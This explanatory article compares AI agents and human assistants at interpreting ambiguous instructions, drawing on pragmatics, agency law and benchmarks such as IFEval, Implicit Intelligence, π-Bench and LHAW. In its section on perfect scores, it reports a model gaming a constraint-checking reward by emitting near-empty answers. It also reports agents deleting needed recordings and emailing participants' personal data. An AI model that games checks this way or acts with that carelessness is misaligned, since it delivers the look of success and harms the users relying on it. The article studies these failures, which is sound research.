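# Testing whether AI understands ambiguous instructions better than human assistants

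## What it means to understand an ambiguous instruction better than a person

An instruction usually leaves out part of what the person wants, so an assistant has to fill in the rest from knowledge of the task, the circumstances and the person. Secretaries, junior lawyers and shop assistants have always done this. AI agents, which are programs built on a large language model that can also take actions such as sending mail or changing a calendar, now do it too, and researchers have begun to test how well they infer the intended meaning. Whether an AI does this better than a competent human assistant depends partly on the test results and partly on what "understands better" means. The phrase can express at least four different claims, and a test that supports one may provide little evidence for another.

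Suppose an executive writes to her assistant, "Clear my Thursday afternoon so I can get to Leo's play." That afternoon she has a one-to-one with a member of staff at one o'clock, a supplier review at half past two and a board call at four. She didn't say which of these to move, whether the board call counts, or whom to tell, so the assistant must decide.

### Principals, delegates and unclear instructions

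The executive is the *principal*, the person who gives the instruction and whose wishes it expresses. The assistant, human or AI, is the *delegate*, who carries it out for her. AI research has adopted these terms. *CalBench* (2026), a test in which several AI assistants with private calendars must agree on a schedule, describes recent work that expects an assistant to show its user care, loyalty and confidentiality while it completes the task. Confidentiality matters even in routine tasks. For example, when the assistant gives the supplier a new time, it probably does not need to mention Leo.

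In American law, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which Open Casebook's *Agency* reproduces in part, sets a standard for how a delegate should read a principal's words. A reading is reasonable if it reflects any meaning that the delegate knows the principal attaches to the words. A delegate without such knowledge must read them as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context. The delegate may also do what is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. In the casebook's example, a delegate told to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a gaming system. Under this standard, an assistant who knows that the executive always means "from three o'clock" when she writes "afternoon" should read the word that way. An assistant who lacks this knowledge has a harder task with the same sentence.

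An *ambiguous* instruction has two or more possible readings. An *underspecified* instruction omits information that the delegate needs to do the task as the principal wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) carefully separates the two, which people conflate in everyday speech. If a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto announces a visit to "one of my sisters", the phrase has one clear meaning but doesn't specify which sister. The executive's message is both ambiguous and underspecified. It could mean emptying the whole afternoon or freeing as much of it as the play requires, and it omits what should happen to the displaced meetings.

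Neither fault necessarily causes trouble. A diner who orders filet mignon does not need to say that it should be cooked, because the setting makes that clear, just as it is clear that a customer at the butcher's expects it raw. Likewise, a sentence can be ambiguous on paper but clear to everyone who hears it, so a collection of ambiguous sentences will not necessarily be hard to interpret.

### What the words mean and what the speaker means

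Someone who hears "Could you close the door?" does not usually answer "yes", because the words form a question but the speaker is making a request, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, gave the standard account of this gap. He separated what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker *implicates*, which the hearer must infer. Even to know what the executive has said, the assistant must identify Leo, work out which Thursday she means, and decide whether Leo is acting in the play or wrote it.

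To work out what the speaker means, the hearer assumes that the speaker is cooperating, which Grice described as following a set of maxims. The maxims of *quantity* and *manner* matter most for instructions. Under the first, a speaker should give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. Under the second, a speaker should be clear, which means avoiding obscurity and ambiguity and being brief and orderly. The hearer combines these maxims with the words, the context and background knowledge, and assumes that all of this is available to both of them.

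Applied to the example, the reasoning runs as follows. The executive could have stopped at "Clear my Thursday afternoon". She added a reason. If she is giving no more information than the assistant needs, then the assistant needs the reason, most plausibly to decide which meetings are in the way. So the play sets the limit, and if it starts at seven the one o'clock meeting can stay. (Grice himself doubted whether "no more than required" is a separate maxim, since the demand for relevance may do the same work. The inference goes through either way.)

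The same premises also support a different conclusion. She may have mentioned Leo to show how much the afternoon matters to her, so that even the board call should go. Grice held that when several explanations would each make sense of a speaker's words, the speaker implicates a disjunction of them (this one or that one), and that if the list of explanations is open, the implied meaning is indeterminate. This complicates writing an *answer key*, the record of which interpretation a test counts as correct, and researchers disagree about who should decide what goes in it.

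*Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) classes an incomplete instruction as a violation of Grice's maxim of quantity and an ambiguous one as a violation of his maxim of manner. Its example is "Can you grab that notebook?", from a speaker who probably means the red one on the desk near the listener. The scheme is useful for building test items, but it fits Grice only loosely, because his maxim of quantity requires only as much information as the exchange needs. The executive's eleven words may be enough for the assistant who booked the tickets but far too few for a temp who started on Monday.

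### Shared understanding

How much an instruction needs to say depends on what the two people already share. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) call their mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions *common ground*, and adding to it *grounding*. They divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence that they understood. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". On their account, Alan has not managed to ask his question until Barbara shows that she has understood it.

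The two parties aim at understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", and that criterion is stricter when the stakes are higher. A misunderstanding about the one-to-one calls for an apology, but one about the board call may do much more harm, so the assistant should seek firmer evidence of understanding there. The reply "I've moved the one o'clock and the supplier to Friday; the board call still stands" is much stronger evidence than "OK" because it shows the executive how the assistant interpreted the instruction and lets the executive correct it.

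Clark and Brennan also hold that people try to minimise their combined effort, so a short, unclear message can be sensible. The executive types it in ten seconds, and answering one question afterwards may take her less effort than writing a full brief. Having to ask therefore doesn't by itself show that a delegate has understood less well. The effort involved also depends on the medium. By email both sides can reread and revise, but a reply may take hours and the reader has to reconstruct what it answers. A delegate can also shift the effort onto the principal. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tests AI systems for this habit, along with overlong replies and a tendency to answer in a single turn.

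### Inference, elicitation and commitment

The delegate's work has three parts. *Intent inference* is working out what the principal wants from the information already at hand. *Elicitation* is asking for more information about what the principal wants. *Commitment* is the point at which the delegate stops gathering information and acts on one reading.

Inferring what someone meant, knowing when to ask, and waiting for the answer are separate skills, and a delegate can be good at one and bad at another. A secretary who has worked for an executive for ten years may immediately infer that the board call stays, because the executive has never missed one, but then postpone the supplier review without asking when the play starts. A temp who doesn't know the executive's habits may ask when the play starts and get everything right. An AI agent may describe both readings accurately and ask a sensible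 question about the board call, but send the board the executive's apologies before she answers.

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) compared how often models recognise ambiguity with how often they ask about it. They gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones fairly often, in many cases 60% to 80% of the time, though many also called clear questions ambiguous. When asked the questions directly, the models nearly always answered, and even the model that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Newer systems have replaced all ten models, so the figures describe a past generation, but the distinction between noticing an ambiguity and asking about it applies to any assistant, human or AI.

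Experimenters can isolate the effect of asking questions by changing what the delegate knows at the start. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests four recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, on 43 planning tasks under two conditions. The model either has to ask a simulated operator for the hidden facts or receives them all in advance. If an assistant knows the play's start time and the board's rules on attendance but still plans Thursday badly, better questions would not have helped.

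*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) scores three parts separately: the assistant's initial guess, what the conversation adds, and when the assistant commits to acting. The assistant talks to a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the principal, and after each turn it ranks 15 candidate versions of the task in a separate thread. Its score is 1 − (rank − 1)/14, where rank is the position of the correct version, so first place earns 1 and last place 0. If an assistant ranks the right plan for Thursday eighth after reading the message and second after asking one question, its initial guess scores 0.5 and the conversation adds 0.43. The moment of commitment is the turn at which it acts. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.4 committed after about one to two turns across shopping, office work and coding, while the small open model Qwen3.5-9B took six to eight.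 Despite the difference in turns, the two picked the right product at similarly low rates on the vaguest shopping requests, 13% and 16%.

### Four claims

Someone who asserts that an AI understands ambiguous instructions better than a human delegate may mean any of the following:

1. Given the same text, the AI picks the intended reading more often.
2. Given the chance to ask, the AI gets more results right at equal cost to the principal.
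3. Principals endorse the AI's work more often.
4. The AI is superior across principals and across kinds of task.

Better guessing from the same text is the easiest kind of better understanding to test. Both sides need the same message and background material, neither may ask questions, and the answer key must be fixed beforehand. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) comes close to this design. It gave 52 people the same information as one version of its AI agent, and a simulated principal issued identical instructions to both. But doing better on this test is little evidence of doing better when questions are allowed. If nothing in the executive's calendar or mail gives the time of the play, even the best guesser can only guess, and a mediocre one who asks will do better. In the human comparison by Dai and colleagues, the people's lead came from communication,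 not inference.

Once questions are allowed, the experimenter must choose how heavily to penalize them. Dai and colleagues multiply the final ranking score by 1.5 and subtract 0.02 for each turn. Moving the right answer up one place out of 15 is then worth about 0.107, which offsets five extra turns. An experimenter who puts a higher value on a busy executive's attention would set a larger penalty, and might rank the same delegates differently. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, instead give their simulated user a limited patience budget. Each question reduces it, a rejected proposal reduces it further, and a delegate without enough left to ask another question must act on what it knows. Both methods leave out some of the burdens that Clark and Brennan list, such as the effort of reading a six-part question or the wait for a reply. Two delegates who take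 the same number of turns may therefore burden the principal differently, so a fair test would also record her time or ask her how burdensome the exchange was.

Matching the answer key does not guarantee that the principal will endorse the result. One reason is that a delegate can identify the task and then do it badly. The 14 models that Dai and colleagues tested performed almost equally well on shopping tasks with full instructions, but their average ranking scores for working out what a vague user wanted ranged from 0.28 to 0.81, so ability at one is a poor guide to ability at the other. Another reason is that principals change their minds. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, a question can prompt the simulated user to reconsider, and the user does not announce the change in full. When asked about the board call, the executive may realise that she really wants to drop the supplier review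 instead. The outcome she approves on Thursday would then be wrong by an answer key written on Monday.

Evidence of endorsement therefore has to come from real principals who have something at stake and who judge the work without knowing whether a person or an AI did it. They also need to see what the delegate did, as well as the finished work. An executive may be delighted with a summary but change her mind when she learns what the assistant told the chairman.

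The claim that an AI understands ambiguous instructions better in general requires the most evidence of the four. One executive wants to be asked about every meeting and another resents the first question, so a delegate that suits one may irritate the other. Tasks vary at least as much. Dai and colleagues had 50 people play the shopping assistant across five products, and overall the people found the right item 48% of the time, against 37% for the best model. But GPT-5.4-mini beat the people on dog treats (85% to 67%) and toiletry bags (69% to 33%), and lost to them on antacids, wellington boots and travel mugs. A test with only the first two products would have put that model ahead, 77% to 50%. The samples are small, and the human figure for toiletry bags has a standard error of 21 points, so the individual reversals are uncertain too. More runs on the same five products would reduce the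 error for those products only. A general claim requires many tasks, drawn from a range the experimenter has stated in advance, and many principals to set them.

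## Tests of doing what was said and what was left unsaid

Most tests of how well AI follows instructions give only indirect evidence about these four claims, because they state every requirement in the prompt and check whether the answer meets it. Newer tests leave requirements out of the prompt and score whether the assistant meets them anyway. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

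### Constraints that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents IFEval, a test that uses only instructions a short program can verify, such as writing 450 to 500 words, avoiding commas, or mentioning a keyword three times. It leaves out instructions like "write with a funny tone" because graders may disagree about whether a response is funny. Each of its 541 prompts adds one or more instructions, drawn from 25 types, to an ordinary task. The researchers used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, then checked every prompt by hand.

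The program marks each answer under two rules. The strict rule checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. The loose rule also checks versions with the bold-type markings, first line or last line removed, in every combination, and accepts the answer if any version complies. This allows a model to open with "Sure, here it is:" and still pass, but it can also let through an answer that is one line too long. The stricter measure of overall performance is the share of prompts in which the model met every constraint. GPT-4 scored 76.9% on this measure in 2023, and met 83.6% of the constraints counted individually. By June 2026 LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed an open model at 95%.

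One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requests the name, place and year in fewer than 487 words. The scoring program checks only the word count, so an answer that credits the wrong engineer passes. IFEval also can't measure how well a model handles ambiguous instructions, because its designers chose constraints that leave almost nothing to interpret.

Later tests kept the method and made the constraints harder. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, argued that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of constraint, learning to follow those but not unfamiliar ones. Their replacement, IFBench, attaches 58 new constraints, such as writing two statements for every question, to 300 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. The team collected some constraints from people who use language models and wrote the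 others themselves. In 2025 strong models such as Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50%. In November 2026 the top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, was 83.3%, by Grok 4.3.

Models with strong general ability do not always score high on IFBench. Ai2 (2026), the research institute that built the test, reported in May that the leading Claude models scored between 54% and 59%, although one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was near the top of Artificial Analysis's overall ranking. Ai2 concedes that each constraint may seem arbitrary on its own, but argues that users often ask for several things at once and that missing one can ruin the answer.

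Some newer tests also check the content of the answer. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tests models on drafting documents under as many as 80 constraints, most of which apply to a single section. One language model proposed the content requirements, which cover what a section must discuss, and another judges whether the draft meets them. The judge agreed only moderately with human annotators, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 when each constraint belonged to a named section, but 0.71 when the constraints applied to the whole document. Kimi K3, an open model, had the best overall average, 0.90.

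In one of these tasks, the model must write a section in German on the history of the Ice Hockey World Championships and use the word "tournament" at least three times. A human writer would probably ask why a German text needs an English word, but in this test the model should simply comply. In IFEval, IFBench and LIFT-Bench, the prompt contains everything the scorer will look for, so nobody has to write hidden requirements. All three report scores for models only. People might well do worse than current models at keeping exact ratios of sentence types, but that would show a difference in care and counting, and would be weak evidence of who better understands what a principal wants.

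### Perfect scores and unstated wishes

A model can earn full marks for meeting a prompt's constraints without doing the task the prompt states. Goldstein and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on constraints from the IFBench team's training set, and rewarded it whenever a program confirmed that it had met them. By step 180 of training, the reward had reached its maximum of 1.0, while the median length of the model's answers to a separate set of prompts had fallen from 114 words to 28.5. It fell further, to 18 words, by step 390. Some answers contained little except the words the constraint required. Later ones included empty headings and a single phrase repeated at length.

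Pyatkin and colleagues had seen a milder form of the same problem. If a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, the constraint conflicts with writing a good recipe. Many models prioritized the quality of the recipe, whereas models trained on checkable constraints tended to prioritize the constraint.

When Goldstein and colleagues added content requirements to the reward, the same small model no longer collapsed in this way. But adding requirements can't cover a wish that nobody wrote down. Suppose a program scores the executive's assistant only on whether her calendar is empty on Thursday afternoon. An assistant that deletes all three meetings and tells nobody gets 100%, the same as one that finds a new time for each meeting and writes to everyone involved.

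### Requirements hidden in a simulated phone

*AURA* (2026) uses a language model to score each answer twice, once for the question as worded and once for the need behind it. Someone who asks where a colleague is, for example, may want to know whether the colleague is free. Across 100 such queries, a system that answered only the literal question covered 22% of the implicit needs. An ordinary agent that could reason and look things up covered 73%. Adding a step for inferring intent raised this to 80%, so most of the improvement came without it.

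*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests assistants on requirements that the user leaves unstated but the assistant could discover by looking. Its 205 scenarios use a simulated iPhone. The assistant receives a short request and a list of apps and settings with the actions it can take in each, but it can't see their contents until it opens them. A language model simulates the phone and returns the result of each action. The assistant may take up to 50 steps and may not ask the user any questions.

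Both researchers work at Labelbox, whose public leaderboard, *Implicit intelligence*, describes two of the scenarios. In one, a user asks the assistant to delete old interview files to free up storage. The phone holds six recordings. Four are older than a 90-day retention policy allows, but two of those four belong to unfinished tasks in the Reminders app. Gemini 3 Flash checked Reminders and deleted only the other two old recordings. GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 went by date alone and deleted all four.

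In the other, a student asks the assistant to email a psychology lab report. Three PDFs could be the report, and two of them contain participants' names and dates of birth. Claude Opus 4.6 read all three and sent only the one without personal data. GPT-5 sent files without opening them, disclosing raw participant data.

Each scenario has a rubric, a short list of yes-or-no conditions about what the assistant did or how it left the phone. Another language model checks the conditions, and the assistant passes only if it meets all of them. In one scenario, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so they can both listen to a podcast, each with one earbud. To pass, the assistant must connect the AirPods, switch to mono so that both earbuds carry the full sound, centre the left-right balance, and leave the podcast playing.

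The best model in the paper, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 48.3% of scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.6 leads the later leaderboard with 53.2%. These figures give no credit for partial success, and Claude Opus 4.6 met about 75% of the conditions in an average scenario. If every scenario had four conditions and the model met each with an independent probability of 0.75, it would pass only 0.75⁴, or about 32%, of them. Its higher pass rate suggests that the conditions it missed were concentrated in the harder scenarios.

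Rankings on this test differ from rankings on IFBench. According to Ai2, Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.0% on IFBench, GPT-5.4 with extra reasoning effort scored 73.9%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored no more than 58.6%. On Labelbox's leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.7 leads the three with 42.4%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 30.2% and GPT-5.4 with 25.9%. Three models are too few to establish a general pattern, and newer systems have overtaken all of them, but the change in order is consistent with the tests measuring different abilities.

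Many of the failures in Implicit Intelligence happened because models didn't check relevant information. In one scenario, a user wants captions for a lecture playing on an Apple TV, which has its own caption settings. Most models turned on captions in the iPhone's settings without checking where the lecture was playing. A model that had read the device's status might have understood the request. The score therefore depends on both how well a model infers intent and how diligently it checks. That is a fair way to judge an assistant, but it makes a low score weaker evidence of a failure to understand.

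How the team wrote the hidden requirements affects the scores even more. A language model drafted each scenario, and a leading AI model then attempted it. If the attempt succeeded, the drafting model changed the scenario to make the next attempt fail, for instance by adding a condition on timing or a side effect. One of the researchers then revised the draft. Two independent experts checked that the assistant could discover the requirement, that users in general would expect it, and that the conditions were objective. The team kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed it completely.

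The team threw out every scenario that all the leading models handled correctly, and such cases may make up most of everyday life, so the pass rate is not an estimate of how often AI misses what people leave unsaid. The scores are still useful for comparing models, though the filtering may have put the models used in it at a disadvantage.

### Wishes that emerge over many sessions

A human assistant learns an employer's habits over months, and a test made of isolated requests does not measure this. *π-Bench* (May 2026) consists of 100 tasks for five simulated users: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each user gives the assistant 20 tasks in separate sessions. Files carry over between sessions, and some later tasks depend on decisions or preferences from earlier ones.

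A session opens with a deliberately incomplete request. For example, the researcher may ask for a one-week meal plan at 20 to 30 yuan without repeating the body measurements, nutritional figures or table layout that matter to him. The benchmark contains 524 of these unstated requirements, called hidden intents. Each must be something the assistant can find in earlier sessions or in the files, or learn by asking a specific question.

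GPT-5.4 plays the user. After each reply from the assistant, it sorts the hidden intents into those that the assistant has satisfied without being told, those that the assistant has asked about, and those still open. (The paper labels an intent "inferred" when the assistant asked about it, although asking is elicitation.) If the assistant has neither satisfied an open intent nor asked about one, the user volunteers one, and the session continues until none remains open. *Proactivity* is the share of intents that the assistant satisfied or asked about before the user had to supply them:

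proactivity = (intents satisfied unprompted + intents asked about) / all hidden intents

An assistant scores 3/5, or 60%, if it faces five hidden intents, acts on two, asks about one and waits for the user to supply the other two.

*Completeness* is the share of items on a separate checklist that the finished work meets, such as whether the right file exists or the order contains the right product. Programs check the exact conditions, and GPT-5.4 judges the rest. By the end of the session the user has supplied whatever the assistant missed, so completeness mostly measures whether the assistant can carry out requirements once it has them, while proactivity measures who had to bring them up.

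GPT-5.4 had the highest average proactivity of the nine models, 67.0%, with a completeness of 65.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a proactivity of 65.5% and a completeness of 67.6%. The two measures differed most clearly for Kimi K2.5, which scored 61.6% on completeness but only 43.1% on proactivity. It could often do the work, but the user had to keep supplying what was missing. In tasks where one lawyer hands a case to another, completeness averaged 84% across models and proactivity 38%. The models could draft the document, but they often left the user to point out missing materials and follow-up work.

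The researchers ran three models on later tasks without the earlier sessions those tasks depended on, which provides a check that the hidden intents are not arbitrary. Proactivity fell by 9.5 points on average and completeness by only 2.5. The models had evidently been using the user's history, much as the assistant who knows that "afternoon" means "from three o'clock" uses the executive's.

The proactivity formula gives equal credit for a correct guess and a well-aimed question. It deducts nothing for off-target questions, so an assistant could in principle raise its score by asking a long list of questions that would annoy the executive. In practice, the models asked about few of the hidden intents. GPT-5.4 satisfied 57% of them without asking, asked the user about another 12%, and left the user to supply the remaining 31%. No other model asked about a larger share.

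Annotators wrote the hidden intents and the checklists, working from the routines and materials of specialists in each field. Experts carried out the tasks themselves to produce reference solutions. Three experts also reviewed the grading in 120 sessions, and disagreed with 2.7% of the checklist judgements and 1.5% of the judgements about hidden intents. This low disagreement shows that the grader applied the annotators' requirements consistently, which largely answers the worry that GPT-5.4 acts as the user, the grader and one of the models being tested. It doesn't establish whether those requirements were the right ones.

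### Why these scores need a human baseline

Implicit Intelligence and *π-Bench* have no human baseline, unlike IntentGrasp and XYBench, which compare people and models on the same questions. People who worked on the two tests wrote requirements, reviewed them, prepared reference solutions or audited grades, but none of them had to work out the unstated requirements from the request alone, as the AI did. An expert who prepares a reference solution already knows what the user wants, and a reviewer who has read the rubric cannot easily judge how many people would have thought of each condition unaided.

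Without a human baseline, the best model's 53% pass rate doesn't show whether it does better or worse than human assistants. The model would be far behind if competent assistants passed 90% of the same scenarios, but well ahead if they passed 35%.

The AirPods scenario shows the difficulty with a single requirement. According to Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 89% of the models they examined switched on mono audio, but only 11% also centred the balance. Perhaps most people would check the balance too, or perhaps they would adjust it only after the colleague complained that her side was too quiet. If 18 out of 20 competent people centred it unprompted, the models missed something that a principal could reasonably expect. If only two did, the models performed about as well as people, and the requirement reflects its author's knowledge of iPhones more than a reasonable expectation.

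Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge this problem in another scenario, which they say may test knowledge of the iPhone more than reasoning about the user. A phone set to Swahili, with Kenya as its region, cannot show live captions in Swahili, so the assistant must choose British English for the captions without changing the phone's own language. Models missed this in 88% of the relevant cases. The researchers also note that their own perspective shaped the requirements, which may not represent what users of other ages and cultures expect.

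Even the interview recordings example is ambiguous, because a 90-day retention policy may mean that the user must keep recordings for at least 90 days or must destroy them afterwards. If it means the latter, deleting all four files could be correct despite the open tasks. A careful human assistant would probably ask, but the test forbids questions. An assistant trained to look for unstated wishes everywhere may also start silently changing instructions that were already clear.

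To apply the law's reasonable-person standard to these tests, researchers would likewise need to know what reasonable people do when given the same request, files and time. The expert reviewers agreed that the requirements were fair, which is some evidence, but weaker than watching people try to meet them.

Adding human scores to Implicit Intelligence would not make the comparison fair, because the team selected scenarios for being hard for AI models, not for people. If people took the test and outscored the models, some of their lead would come from that selection. A fair comparison would need scenarios chosen without regard to how either side performs.

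## Tests of when an AI should ask before acting

*Implicit Intelligence* forbids questions, and *π-Bench* does not penalize them. In ordinary work an assistant may ask questions, but each one takes some of the principal's time. A test of when to ask therefore needs a standard for whether a question is worth that time, and a short calculation provides one.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the assistant's best reading of an instruction has probability *p* of being right. Acting on a wrong reading costs *L*, and a question that fully settles the matter costs *c*. If the assistant acts at once, its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, it loses c and then gets the task right. So it should ask when

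(1 − p)L > c

If a mistake about the supplier review would take the executive an hour to fix, and answering a question would take her five minutes, then L = 60 and c = 5. When the assistant is 80% sure of its reading, acting has an expected loss of 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes, so it should ask. When it is 95% sure, the expected loss is 3 minutes, so it should act. Asking and acting break even at p = 1 − c/L, or about 92%. A mistake about the board call might take ten hours to fix, in which case the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99% sure, consistent with Clark and Brennan's stricter criterion for higher stakes.

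The rule depends on a good estimate of p. An assistant that is 95% sure but right only 80% of the time will act without asking and lose 12 minutes on average, when a question would have taken 5. The rule also assumes that the assistant can't find the answer itself. If the theatre tickets are in the executive's mail, the assistant should look there first, because that takes none of her time.

The burden of a question is harder to measure than a figure of five minutes suggests. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) list three parts: the interruption, the delay while work waits for a reply, and the trust an assistant loses by asking too much. They say an ideal agent would ask whenever the expected value of the information exceeds this burden, but they measure only the benefits of asking and leave the combined calculation to later work.

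### Choosing which question to ask

An assistant that has decided to ask must still choose a question. One method is to pick the question with the highest *expected information gain*, the amount by which the answer should reduce the assistant's uncertainty. Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of reading i. The expected gain is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after it, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

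Suppose the assistant is considering three plans for Thursday. It assigns a 50% probability to moving only the supplier review, 25% to moving the review and the board call, and 25% to moving all three meetings. Its uncertainty is 1.5 bits. "Should I move the board call?" is equally likely to get a "yes" or a "no". A "no" leaves one plan and no uncertainty, while a "yes" leaves two equally likely plans, or 1 bit. On average, 0.5 bits remain, so asking removes 1 bit. Asking "Should I move the one-to-one?" removes only about 0.81 bits on average, because the assistant already expects a "no".

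A question can reveal much about the principal without changing what the assistant should do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers yields information but doesn't help the agent choose, whereas asking for the latest acceptable arrival time does. Likewise, an assistant with no idea whether Leo wrote the play or is acting in it could gain a full bit of information by asking, but the answer wouldn't affect any meeting.

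*CLEAT* therefore defines the value of a question as the expected result if the agent asks it, minus the expected result if the agent carries on alone. Both results include any penalties the task sets for interaction. To estimate the difference during training, the researchers restart a conversation from the same point several times, with and without the question, and compare the average scores. A question's value also depends on which agent asks it, because an agent may ignore a good answer or misuse it.

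### Deleting information from complete tasks

To find out whether questions improve the work, an experimenter needs tasks with a known correct result. The usual method is to take a complete task that a program can score, delete part of the instruction, and run the assistant under three conditions: with the complete task, with the shortened task and no questions, and with the shortened task and someone to ask. The share of lost performance that questions restore is then

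(score with questions − score without) / (score on the complete task − score without)

For IN3, an early test from *Tell Me More!* (2024), Qian, He and colleagues had GPT-4 generate tasks from human-written examples. Annotators then marked which tasks were vague, what details were missing and how much each detail mattered. For "Locate the best yoga class in my city", they gave the city the highest importance rating and the meaning of "best" the middle one. Students played the users. GPT-4's questions covered 75% of the most important missing details, and it correctly judged whether a task was vague 82% of the time. But 95 of the 108 test tasks were vague, so a model that called every task vague would have scored 88%, higher than any model in the study.

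For *AMBIG-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 real bug reports whose fixes can be checked with automated tests, and had GPT-4o rewrite each as a summary that left out much of the detail. Another copy of GPT-4o had the full report and answered questions from the agent fixing the bug. When required to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80% of their scores on the full reports. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 61%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

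Some of that improvement evidently came from facts that were never in the original report, rather than from restoring what the researchers had deleted. The simulated user knew which files needed changing and would name them if asked. Claude Sonnet 3.5 repaired 60% of the faults for which it obtained file locations and 38% of the rest, though the faults in the two groups may have differed in difficulty.

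In a second experiment, each agent received either the full report or the summary and could choose whether to ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4, told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, failed to ask about 44% of the summaries and asked needlessly about 8% of the full reports. Stronger encouragement to ask cut these errors to 18% and 3%. With the same encouragement, Llama 3.1 asked about 94% of the summaries, but also about 93% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Both Llama and Qwen distinguished summaries from full reports at about the level of chance.

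LHAW applies deletion more systematically. Pu and colleagues made 285 incomplete variants of tasks from three existing tests, which cover online tool use (MCP-Atlas), office work in a simulated company (TheAgentCompany) and software repair (SWE-Bench Pro). A language model labeled each removable piece of the instruction as a goal, constraint, input or context, and estimated how critical it was and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers then deleted one or two pieces and ran agents on each variant several times. They called a variant *outcome-critical* if every attempt failed, *divergent* if some attempts succeeded and the results varied, and *benign* if the agents reliably filled the gap themselves.

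The trial runs also showed that some deletions had left a clear but different task. For example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" became "Find me all users". An agent that lists everyone has followed the instruction correctly and has no reason to ask, so the researchers discarded such variants.

The table below gives the results on the 100 MCP-Atlas variants. Success means at least one of three attempts passed. The last column divides the gain, in percentage points, by the number of questions the model asked.

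| Model | Runs with a question | Questions per run that had any | Success without questions | Success with questions | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 1.10 | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 1.06 | 46% | 72% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 1.73 | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 1.11 | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 1.05 | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |

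Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded on all 100 complete tasks, so questions restored 31 of the 53 points it had lost, or 58%. This probably understates the benefit, because the researchers had kept only tasks that Opus and two other models passed at least once in three attempts. This set all three models' complete-task scores at 100%, and a fresh run would likely have produced somewhat lower scores.

GPT-5.2 seems to have asked more than it needed to here, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained the same 32 points while asking far less. On software repair, however, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above its score on the complete tasks, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing. Newer models have replaced all five, but a habit of asking can clearly help in one kind of work and not in another.

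### When the answer arrives and what is missing

An agent that does ask can still fail by asking too late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, May 2026) tested timing on 84 of the LHAW variants, with the agents' ability to ask switched off. The researchers instead supplied the missing information in a message from the user, after 10% to 90% of the number of actions the complete task normally took. This separates the value of an answer from the agent's skill in seeking it.

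On the MCP-Atlas tasks with a missing goal, agents succeeded 80% of the time with the complete instruction and 40% when nobody supplied the goal. They succeeded 78% of the time if they received the goal 10% of the way through and 50% if they received it at 30%. By 70%, receiving it no longer helped. Supplying a missing input, such as which file to use, helped less, but the benefit faded more gradually. Agents succeeded 46% of the time with an early answer, 36% with one at the halfway point, and 33% with none. An agent can sometimes find a missing file by exploring, but it must start again if it has built the wrong thing.

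In their abstract, Gulati and colleagues go further and say that an agent given any answer after the midpoint does worse than one given no answer. Their figures for software repair contradict this. Even at the 90% point, agents succeeded 71% of the time when given a missing goal and 46% when not. The rates were 68% and 56% for a missing constraint, and 75% and 63% for a missing input. Each comparison covers only 21 to 31 model-task pairs, but none suggests that a late answer does harm.

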